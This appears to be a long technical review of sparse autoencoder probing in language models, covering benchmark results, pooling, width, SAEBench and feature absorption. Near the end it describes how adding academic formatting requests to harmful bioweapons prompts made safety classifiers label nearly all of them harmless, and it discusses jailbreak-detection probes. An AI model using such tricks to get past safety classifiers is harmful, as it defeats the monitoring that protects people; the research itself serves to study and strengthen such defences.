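The practitioner used SAE probes on only 14 of the 113 tasks, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero on the other 99. If $\Delta$ were −0.01 on each of the 14, the average across all tasks would be about −0.001. A small negative average could therefore reflect a noticeable loss on those 14 tasks, or a mixture of gains and losses.

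Chance also affects which probe is chosen. With 1,024 texts, the validation set has about 205. At that size, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of about 0.02 for a probe with an AUC of 0.9 and equal numbers of positives and negatives. Two probes scored on the same texts share some of this error, but a lead of 0.005 would still mean little. The team added probes from three SAE widths at two probe sizes, so there were six more chances for a lucky validation score. They acknowledge that this could put SAE probes at a disadvantage. They also compared the best SAE probes with the baselines without the selection step, and the SAE probes still scored lower on average.

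A smaller leak in the opposite direction should have helped the SAE probes, if it had any effect. The team used test scores to decide that a high L0 and probe sizes of 16 and 128 were good choices for SAE probes. They disclosed this and argued that trends across so many datasets are the sort of general advice a practitioner would have anyway.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

In theory, SAE probes are more likely to help when labels are few or poor, because they fit at most 128 weights, while a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B fits more than 3,000. The team tested this in three ways.

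To test the effect of scarce data, the researchers trained probes on 20 different numbers of texts, from 2 to 1,024, and always tested on the full test set. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any size. The selection procedure often picked them when there were very few training texts, but mostly because many methods get a perfect validation score on a handful of texts, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

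The ranking of latents may be less reliable when there are few texts. With 20 texts, some irrelevant latents will by chance have very different mean activations on the positives and the negatives, and this can happen to more latents in an SAE with 1 million than in one with 16,000. Most latents are inactive on any given text, which limits the problem. The team compared widths using the large training sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether width becomes harmful when there are few labels.

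For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and used the same share in the test set. The procedure picked SAE probes more often near the extremes, but again there was no average gain. In some settings across these experiments, it picked them on as many as 40 datasets, so the lack of improvement isn't simply due to SAE probes never being picked.

To test the effect of label noise, the team flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels, in 11 steps, and kept the test labels clean. At 50%, the labels no longer carry any information about the concept. The validation labels were also corrupted, so instead of choosing a method by its validation score, the team compared two fixed probes, dense logistic regression and an SAE probe with a width of 16,000 and $m = 128$. The SAE probe did better in many individual cases, but it had no advantage on average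 and did poorly as the noise increased.

For all three kinds of difficult data, the results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar to those on Gemma-2-9B. In standard conditions, unlike on Gemma, the SAE probe won by a wide margin on a few tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. All of these probes read only the last token. SAE probes did better when the team pooled latents over the whole text, but much of that gain disappeared against a stronger baseline.

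### The "living room" latent

A probe may also be used on texts that differ from its training data, which is known as covariate shift. Kantamneni and colleagues built or borrowed shifted test sets for eight tasks, with 300 texts each. Three sets contain texts translated into another language, three have people's names altered or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, and two are deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests. Since validation texts from the original distribution are a poor guide to performance on shifted texts, they again compared a single SAE probe with dense logistic regression, and the SAE probe often generalised worse. They used the SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were already available.

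The clearest case is the task of detecting the phrase "living room". Latent 122774, which an automatic labelling method described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, has a test AUC of 0.999 on the English texts but 0.64 on their French translations. The team then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each version. It was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one.

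Before looking at that latent, the team had suspected that irrelevant latents were hurting the probe. For three of the tasks, one language model described the top eight latents, another ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the team dropped the lowest-ranked latents. Going from eight latents to one improved the shifted AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a question-answering task, but didn't help on a task about politicians. The gain of 0.024 is small compared with the drop of about 0.36 for latent 122774 in French, which removing other latents can't fix because it doesn't make that latent fire.

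Six of the other seven latents were no better. The exception was a latent described as laboratory equipment, which had been ranked last but scored 0.648 in French, slightly above the "living room" latent. The team did not investigate this but suggested that either the description was wrong or the test set contained an unintended clue.

This case shows that a latent can get a near-perfect probing score and still be much narrower than its label. On a benchmark with only English texts, latent 122774 would score almost perfectly, and a more general latent could score at most 0.001 higher. The result does not show that width caused the problem, because the team tested the translations with only one width. An English-only latent could result from feature splitting in a wide SAE or from too little French in the SAE's training text. Running the same task on the SAE with 16,000 latents would help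 to separate these two explanations.

### Eight designs compared

The study also compared eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU SAE to the Matryoshka SAE, at a fixed width to see whether changes in design had improved probing. The SAEs were all for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with several L0 values for each design. For every SAE, the team averaged the test AUC of probes with $m = 16$ over all the datasets, and kept the best L0 for each design.

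The slight upward trend in standard conditions was not significant, and the differences between individual designs were considerably larger. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could only have detected a strong trend. There may also have been a slight improvement in the more difficult conditions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the designs are equally good for probing, but better evidence against large, steady improvements like those that papers on new designs had reported for reconstruction.

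Using the best L0 for each design is fairer in one respect, because designs may need different sparsity levels. But the scores then no longer compare SAEs at equal L0, where the newer designs' advantage in reconstruction shows up. Probe size may also matter. With $m = 16$, a probe can combine several fragments of a split concept, so a design that keeps general concepts in one latent has less to gain than it would with $m = 1$. The team also tested $m = 1$, but only in standard conditions.

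### One layer for every task

A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that using one layer for all tasks is unfair to SAEs, as part of a broader argument that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. Language models may represent a concept with a few clear directions at one layer and only indirectly at another. If layer 20 is the wrong layer for a task, even a perfect SAE will have no latent for the concept there, and a probe on 16 latents will do badly. A dense probe suffers less because it can combine hundreds of weakly related directions, and a neural network can build new combinations of its own. The team had also chosen layer 20 because it suited the baselines. The reader proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver.

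The researchers replied that they would be surprised if this made a big difference, but accepted that it could and that the set-up somewhat favours dense probes. They reported no experiment to settle the question. The objection matters little for the many tasks where probes at layer 20 already have an AUC near 1. It matters more for tasks such as logical entailment, where the dense probe's AUC is well below 1 and the model may represent the answer more clearly elsewhere.

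Probing only layer 20 could also flatten the width curve. If the activations there don't represent a concept in a simple form, the score will stay low however many latents the SAE has. Repeating the width comparison at other layers would test this, but Karvonen and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope series from 16,000 to 1 million latents covers only layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In their own evaluation of these SAEs, sparse probing scores were higher at later layers, so the choice of layer affects the scores, but this alone doesn't show that it changes the effect of width.

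The tasks are now available as the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package that runs them on any SAE compatible with a common SAE library. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used them to test SAEs with 16,000 to 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The standard SAEs largely levelled off as width increased, which is indirect evidence that the width plateau also holds in a second, smaller model. But the paper's own method, BeFOND, kept improving over the same range. BeFOND has no trained encoder and works out the active latents for each input in repeated steps, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the activation.

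The experiment tested both kinds of SAE on the same tasks at the same layer. If BeFOND's gains hold up, easy tasks or a layer that lacks the relevant information can't fully explain why the standard SAEs levelled off in that experiment. The result is recent, though, and comes from the method's inventors. Kantamneni and colleagues also measured width on a different model, so using a fixed layer may still have flattened their curve.

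## Reported gains over ordinary probes, and what stronger baselines did to them

Two groups reported that SAE probes could beat dense probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain across their 113 datasets. The two groups combined latents from all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. One of the two groups compared its SAE probes with dense probes that used only the last token. The other used the whole text for its dense probes too, but pooled the tokens in a way that suits latents better than raw activations.

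### Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic on telling harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set they call "human". Some classifiers used SAE latents and others used raw activations, both from the middle layer of the language model. The team started with an 18-layer model, then moved to an SAE with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model.

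A classifier needs one list of numbers per prompt, so the team used either the last token's values or max-pooling, which keeps the highest value that each latent, or each entry of the raw activations, reaches anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets in the 18-layer model, and they scored best on the synthetic sets in Claude 3 Sonnet. On the "human" set, raw activations had a slight lead in Sonnet, and the last token worked better than max-pooling in the 18-layer model. The team thought max-pooling might overfit to synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

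The clearest gain came on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. The latents reached an AUC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations. By contrast, the "living room" latent did not fire on French text. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that a probe for an English phrase may depend on a single latent for that phrase, while a classifier for dangerous biology can combine many latents, some of which may respond to a topic in any language.

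The SAE used for the 0.96 result was also trained on a mix that was 90% biology data. Oversampling biology improved the latent classifiers on every set except the "human" one. So the comparison on translated prompts mixes the effect of a sparse representation with the effect of a large amount of unlabelled biology text, which the raw-activation classifier could not use.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone and gave its predictions to the latent classifier as an extra input. Where latents had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap. The reconstruction error by itself predicted the labels about as well as the latents did. The team did not pursue this, but suggested that the sparsity penalty shrinks each latent and so leaves part of its direction in the error. If that is right, predicting a label from the error does not prove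 that the SAE missed the concept, because the SAE may still have a good latent for it.

### Summed and binarised latents

The second positive report, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used the public Gemma Scope SAEs on the 2B, 9B and instruction-tuned 9B versions of Gemma 2. The tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), screening harmful prompts, and detecting toxic text in five languages. For each model, the team chose SAEs with an L0 close to 100 from an early, a middle and a late layer.

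Their method adds up each latent over all the tokens instead of reading the last one. It then binarises the result, which means replacing each total with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise:

$$F_i = \sum_t z_{t,i}, \qquad F_i^{\mathrm{bin}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_i > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It also keeps all the latents, up to 131,000, whereas a sparse probe might keep 16 or 128. Logistic regression on these binary values reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) above 0.8, and the 9B models averaged above 0.85. Middle layers usually did slightly better than early or late ones. In the toxicity task, classifiers trained and tested on English could exceed 0.99, but scores fell moderately when classifiers trained on English were tested on another language.

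Gallifant and colleagues compared these scores with two baselines. One was a linear probe on the last token's activation. The other, TF-IDF, ignores the language model and represents a text by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The latents often beat both. But the SAE encoded activations from the whole text, while the probe used only one token's activation and TF-IDF used the whole text without any activations. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of using activations from every token.

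### Why max-pooling suits latents better than raw activations

Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling to give their raw-activation classifier the whole prompt. Max-pooling puts raw activations at a disadvantage, even though it looks like equal treatment.

Suppose activations have only two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the language model represents a concept by a large value of $x_1 - x_2$. One text has two tokens with activations $(2,-1)$ and $(0,2)$. The differences are 3 and −2, so the concept is present on the first token. Another text has activations $(2,2)$ and $(0,1)$. The differences are 0 and −1, so the concept is absent. Max-pooling each entry separately turns both texts into $(2,2)$, so no probe on the pooled values can distinguish them, however much labelled data it is trained on. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on each token can distinguish them, because its maximum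 is 3 on the first text and 0 on the second.

A latent combines the entries of one token's activation before pooling takes the maximum across tokens. Pooling raw entries can take $x_1$ from one token and $x_2$ from another, so the result need not resemble any token's activation. A latent is also never negative and is ideally zero when its concept is absent, so its maximum represents the concept's strongest appearance in the text. For a raw entry, a very negative value may carry as much information as a very positive one, but the maximum discards it.

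Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw entries worked poorly. They also questioned the Anthropic result because it rested on a single classification problem. SAE probes outperform baselines on some datasets, and the bioweapons dataset could be one of them, but the researchers could not check this because they didn't have access to the data.

### A dense probe that can choose its tokens

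A fairer dense baseline would first combine the entries within each token and then pool the results. Kantamneni and colleagues built one with two trained vectors, $q$ and $v$, each as long as an activation:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_r e^{x_r\cdot q}}$$

The product $x_t\cdot v$ is an ordinary dense probe's score for token $t$. The weights $a_t$ are positive and sum to 1, and $q$ determines which tokens get most of the weight. This weighting imitates the attention mechanism inside language models. The Anthropic team had suggested attention-based pooling as a possible improvement for both kinds of classifier. In the two-entry example, setting both $q$ and $v$ to $(1,-1)$ gives a score of 2.97 for the text that contains the concept and −0.27 for the one that doesn't.

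The team then counted how often SAE probes with $m = 128$ won. They won on 2.2% of tasks when they read only the last token. They won on 19.6%, about nine times as many, when they could max-pool their latents while the dense baselines still had only the last token. Their share fell to 8.7% when both sides could use validation data to choose between last-token and pooled probes, and the dense side had the attention-pooled probe.

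These percentages rest on few tasks. The team describes the sample as 60 random datasets, but its table of scores lists 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is thus a matter of five tasks. It also includes the effect of selecting probes on validation data, which is noisy when scores are close. The individual AUCs are more informative:

| Task | Dense, last token | Best SAE probe, last token | Best SAE probe, pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
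|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Neutral sentence pairs | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

On hate speech, the latents score below the last-token dense probe without pooling and clearly above it with pooling, but the pooled latents still score below the attention-pooled probe. On happy tweets and digestive diseases the pooled latents keep a lead, though on the tweets it is only 0.002. The SAE columns show the best of several settings, chosen after the fact, so those scores are slightly inflated. Pooling hurts on the sentence pairs, where the probe has to tell whether one sentence neither follows from nor contradicts another. Knowing which concepts appeared somewhere in the text is little help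 in telling how two sentences relate, and the model may have already computed that relation by the last token.

For the question of width, the increase from 0.674 to 0.788 on hate speech matters more than which method scored higher. It came from giving the probe more tokens, with the same language model and layer. The flat width curve for Gemma-2-9B came from last-token probes, which could miss an improvement if a wider SAE gains latents that respond to particular insults in the middle of a text. Karvonen and colleagues average latents over the whole text, so their comparisons are less likely to miss such improvements.

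### The failed binarisation test

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the binarisation that had worked for Gallifant's team, with the same threshold of 1, but it made their pooled SAE probes worse.

They tried to match the set-up used by Gallifant's team as closely as possible, but two differences could matter. They binarised the maximum of each latent over the text, where Gallifant's team had binarised the sum. A latent with a value of 0.3 on each of five tokens becomes 1 if the sum (1.5) is binarised, but 0 if the maximum (0.3) is. They also kept 128 latents instead of the full list. The pattern of which latents were active may be enough for a probe with tens of thousands of inputs, but a probe with only 128 may also need the strength of each latent.

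The original experiments give some support to this last explanation. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token, and found that binarising these could lower the scores. Binarising the full list did about as well as their best selection without binarisation. The two groups may therefore agree that binarising after selection lowers scores. The failed test does not refute the claim about full lists, which has still not been tested against an attention-pooled dense probe.

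*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses this pair of studies to explain how positive and negative findings can coexist. Gallifant's team showed that pooled latents beat last-token probes on safety tasks, and Kantamneni's team showed that such an advantage shrinks when dense probes can pool as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, since both studies examined pooled latents. The papers also differ in their data, selection of latents and classifiers, and only an experiment that changed one of these at a time could show how much each contributes. The survey proposes using the same data splits, labels and tuning effort for every method.

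### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE probes work better than dense probes on texts unlike their training data. They expected an improvement because a dense probe can exploit any accidental difference between the classes, while a probe on a few latents should be limited to the main concepts.

The task was to detect when a user wants something harmful, whether or not the model complies. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team attached jailbreak texts to some of the harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent by adding an instruction, such as to count the words in the request. The shifted test used prompts from other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from training and two new innocent instructions,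 such as to put the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test 3,850.

The probes used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Dense probes were nearly perfect even on the shifted test. The best single latent did worse, although it came close in some cases. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap but generally still did slightly worse than dense probes. These sparse probes were almost perfect on ordinary test data but lost more performance than the dense probe when the data shifted, the opposite of the prediction.

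The team checked whether its setup had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The public SAEs for this chat model had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, never on the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations significantly improved the single-latent probes, so part of the shortfall came from the training data, but these probes still did not match the dense probe. Adding the probing prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did slightly worse than probes on the original activation, which suggests that the SAE loses some relevant information.

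Max-pooling, which had helped the SAE classifiers at Anthropic, gave only a small advantage here over reading the marker that ends the user's turn. The team attributes this to the model having already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that point. This fits the contrast between hate speech and sentence pairs in the table above. Pooling should help when a label depends on something scattered through the text, but add little when the model has already combined the information in one place.

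The dense probe scored near the ceiling, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing an advantage for SAE probes, but it did show that they performed worse. The dense probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between HarmBench and Alpaca before training the final probes. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have transferred less well.

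Five latents may do so much better than one because the SAE split a single concept of harmful intent into pieces, or because the model never had such a concept and the label combines danger, violence and other concepts. Smith and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority, citing their own and other groups' negative results. They speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, but did not recommend that everyone stop working on them.

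### Would a perfect SAE win?

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that sparse probes on an SAE's latents might not generalise much better than dense probes, even if the SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiment tested the broader hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the SAE would not be to blame if that hypothesis were false.

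The algebra of a sparse probe supports part of this. Let $S$ be the set of chosen latents, $e_i$ the encoder row for latent $i$ and $c_i$ its offset. On any token where all the latents in $S$ are active, each $z_i$ equals $e_i\cdot x + c_i$, and the probe's score is

$$b+\sum_{i\in S} w_i z_i=\Big(b+\sum_{i\in S}w_ic_i\Big)+\Big(\sum_{i\in S}w_ie_i\Big)\cdot x$$

The right-hand side is a dense probe with weights that direct training could also find. The SAE probe's only added capability is that terms drop out of the sum when their latents switch off. Otherwise, it can outperform a dense probe only because it is restricted to a few latents. That restriction matters little with thousands of clean examples, and a perfect SAE would not change this.

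A commenter on the DeepMind post added that a benchmark's definition of "harmful" may differ from the model's. If an SAE latent captures the model's version of the concept, and the two versions agree on nearly all texts, a dense probe will still score higher because it can fit the benchmark's labels, even though the latent describes the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of human labels.

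A DeepMind team member replied that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have been content with a score slightly below the dense probe's, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Still, Smith and colleagues conceded much of the objection in the post itself, writing that they had become more confused about whether even an optimal SAE should beat dense probes under distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues also allowed that a basis of true features might bring only a mild advantage.

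The DeepMind result is a good reason to train a dense probe for detecting harmful prompts. The SAE's loss to a dense probe is weak evidence about whether latents match concepts, because a perfect SAE might lose too. The single-latent scores are better evidence on that question, and they improved when the SAE was trained on more suitable text.

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose which latents a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had removed gender-related latents from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, without needing data in which gender and profession vary independently. A dense probe has no comparable list of parts to remove. Here too, a simple baseline later did well: deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident in the method on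 harder cases, but he still thought the problem suited interpretability.

### Finding faults in datasets

A dense probe needs labels for a concept someone has already named. An SAE learns its latents before anyone chooses a concept to probe for, so it may reveal things nobody was looking for. Several teams that tested SAE probes found faults in their data this way.

CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In the SAE with 1 million latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text and predicts the labels with an AUC of 0.76. It also fired on sentences labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The team then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in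 an earlier check, so the language models may be wrong about some of the 25%.

The team later noticed that logistic regression on the raw activations, trained on the same faulty labels, picked out the same kind of sentence, with the one about tobacco again in the top five. On held-out sentences whose labels the language models had rejected, the latent still matched the language models more often than an SAE probe with $m = 128$, which in turn did considerably better than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over the full held-out set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a lead of 0.20 on those sentences implies a deficit of about 0.07 on the rest. A single latent has little capacity to learn the dataset's errors, which makes it useful for finding them but not better at classifying grammar overall.

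In another dataset, the task was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT-3.5. One latent did this with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistics and measurements, but the team found that it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a last-token probe reads that final position. The team also found this flaw using logistic regression, by running the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing that its highest scores fell on punctuation.

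Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating Alpaca from HarmBench, because only Alpaca, the harmless set, contained questions. They were not sure they would have noticed this difference using dense probes alone, without reading the data by hand, although they expected that running a dense probe over general text would have revealed it.

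Bricken and colleagues used a spurious correlation in their synthetic data to attack their own classifiers. A latent for academic formatting instructions, such as word limits and italics, counted strongly towards "harmless" because harmless prompts in the data contained such instructions more often. The team added each of three formatting requests separately to 300 harmful prompts. Both the raw-activation classifier and the latent-based one then classified nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. For comparison, the team looked for prompts that activated the raw entries with the largest weights. These suggested adding thanks for the reader's help, but that attack mostly failed. The comparison overstates the advantage of latents, though, because single raw entries mix many concepts. Running the whole dense classifier over general text, as in the ChatGPT example, would have been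 a stronger way to search for weaknesses.

SAEs retain some practical advantages for probing. Descriptions of latents are already available for public SAEs, and a probe on latents splits into several separate clues, while a dense probe has a single direction. A team can also debug a dataset meant for a larger model by running it through a small model with good SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known in advance. They see a better case for an SAE when people can reuse its latents across many questions or explore without a fixed target.

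A study outside language shows both uses in one model. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a network that estimates where neutrinos came from, using data from the IceCube detector in Antarctica. A linear probe predicted the network's errors with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the team's tests for that label. Lost information is unlikely to explain this, because the SAE reconstructed more than 99% of the variance. The team also found latents that varied smoothly with a neutrino's direction, which nobody had specified as a target, but none passed a test of whether they still tracked direction once other properties of the events were matched.

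## SAEBench, and whether splitting and absorption explain flat probing scores

A wider SAE may break a general concept into narrower latents. The extra latents would then do little to help a probe for that concept, and might even make it worse. This could explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found that probing scores stayed flat as SAE width increased on Gemma-2-9B. SAEBench is well suited to testing this because it measures both probing and the break-up of concepts on the same SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues released a first version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, with new SAEs and some changed conclusions.

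### Eight measures on more than 200 SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with six target L0 values from 20 to 640 for each. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The designs were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, while P-anneal SAEs use a sparsity penalty that gradually comes closer to a count of active latents. The team trained all of these SAEs on the same text in the same order. To test larger widths, they also ran the benchmark on Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents.

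The probing part of SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The probe has to recognise a profession from a biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament text, the programming language of a piece of code, or the topic of a news story. SAEBench cuts every text to 128 tokens and averages each latent's activation over those tokens, which gave slightly higher accuracy than taking the maximum.

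On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe on individual channels of the residual stream had an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs did clearly better. Another baseline used PCA directions in place of latents. The SAEs' lead over it grew substantially between $m = 1$ and $m = 5$, which suggests some of the concepts need several latents.

Among the SAEs, however, probing accuracy fell within a narrow range across designs and widths. The paper plots the scores for each width but does not tabulate them, so it gives no figure for the effect of doubling the width. It also lists no trend between probing scores and width for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

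Other measures changed more as the SAEs grew:

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt activations | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts when it is active | Improves |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents predict a label | Little difference |
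| Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept lies outside its main latents | Worsens, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted concept | Worsens in most designs, generally improves in Matryoshka SAEs |

The spurious correlation removal test automates the experiment on gender and profession by Marks and his colleagues. The SAEBench team trains a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, sets the latents most associated with gender to zero (typically 20 of them), and measures how much better the classifier then recognises professions. If the SAE spreads gender over more latents, zeroing 20 removes less of it. The decline persisted when the team varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500, so it isn't explained by 20 latents being a smaller fraction of a wide SAE. One appendix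 plot complicates the contrast between designs because it shows ReLU SAEs, which had the lowest scores, also improving from 16,000 to 65,000 latents.

Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, which may have been too few for the wider ones. Karvonen and colleagues checked TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents during training and found that many measures reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, then improved slowly. An SAE with 65,000 latents would reach the same stage at around 115 million tokens, according to the scaling that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 Small. Short training is therefore unlikely to explain all of the flat result, although Karvonen and colleagues warn that small numerical gains can reflect large qualitative ones and that wide SAEs may need more data.

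### How the sparsity penalty breaks up concepts

Researchers knew about feature splitting before SAEBench. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that a single latent for base64 text became three in a wider SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Such latents are still easy to understand, and anyone who wants the general concept can add them up.

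Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which named the problem, gives the example of a latent for words that start with S. It activates on nearly all such words but not on "short", because a latent for the word "short" has absorbed the information about the word's first letter. Anyone who looks only at the texts that activate the general latent most strongly will conclude that it represents "starts with S" and miss the exceptions.

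Their proof shows why training rewards this. Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. An ordinary S word has the activation $f_1$, and "short" has $f_1+f_2$. Now take two latents with these encoder rows $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$e_1=f_1-\delta f_2,\quad e_2=f_2,\qquad d_1=f_1,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1$$

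On an ordinary S word the latents are 1 and 0, whatever the value of $\delta$. On "short" they are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the latents on "short" is $2-\delta$, so the sparsity penalty falls as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta=1$, the general latent is inactive on "short", so the SAE represents it with one active latent instead of two.

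The proof allows decoder directions of any length, but most implementations fix the length at one. With that restriction, the latent for "short" must equal $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same output. The sum still falls, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so the incentive remains but is weaker.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair but still recovered the other two.

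Less tidy data led to partial absorption. In one experiment, the narrow feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The general latent was 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when only the general one was. This harms a probe less than a latent that stays at zero, because a logistic regression can place its cut-off between 0 and 0.67. Another experiment varied the strength of the general feature instead. Its latent fell to 0.22 when the narrow feature was present, and to zero when the general feature was also somewhat weaker than usual.

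*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses the same problem using the mathematics of dictionary learning. It shows that in an optimal solution, no latent is active only when another one is. "Base64" and "ASCII in base64" therefore cannot both have their own latent, even if the language model represents both concepts, so finding them split is little evidence about the model's concepts. The paper also shows that in the limit of extreme width, the SAE keeps refining its categories until every direction in the data has its own latent. The theory describes optimal solutions with the older sparsity penalty. Real SAEs met its conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on datasets less like that data, so the theory may describe their behaviour on probing texts less well.

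### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, because this concept has unambiguous labels and many specific cases. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few example words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a dense probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and none reached the dense probe's F1 score.

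At layer 3, latent 6510 in a 16,000-latent SAE looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead. Latent 1085's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as latent 6510's, but latent 1085's value was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

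The team then switched off each latent in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 before switching it off, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the S direction that latent 1085 had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues also found ordinary splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, the letter L had separate latents for upper and lower case. Increasing the number of latents from $m=1$ to $m=2$ therefore raised the F1 score for L noticeably, while the score for N hardly changed. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, and found more splits in sparser SAEs.

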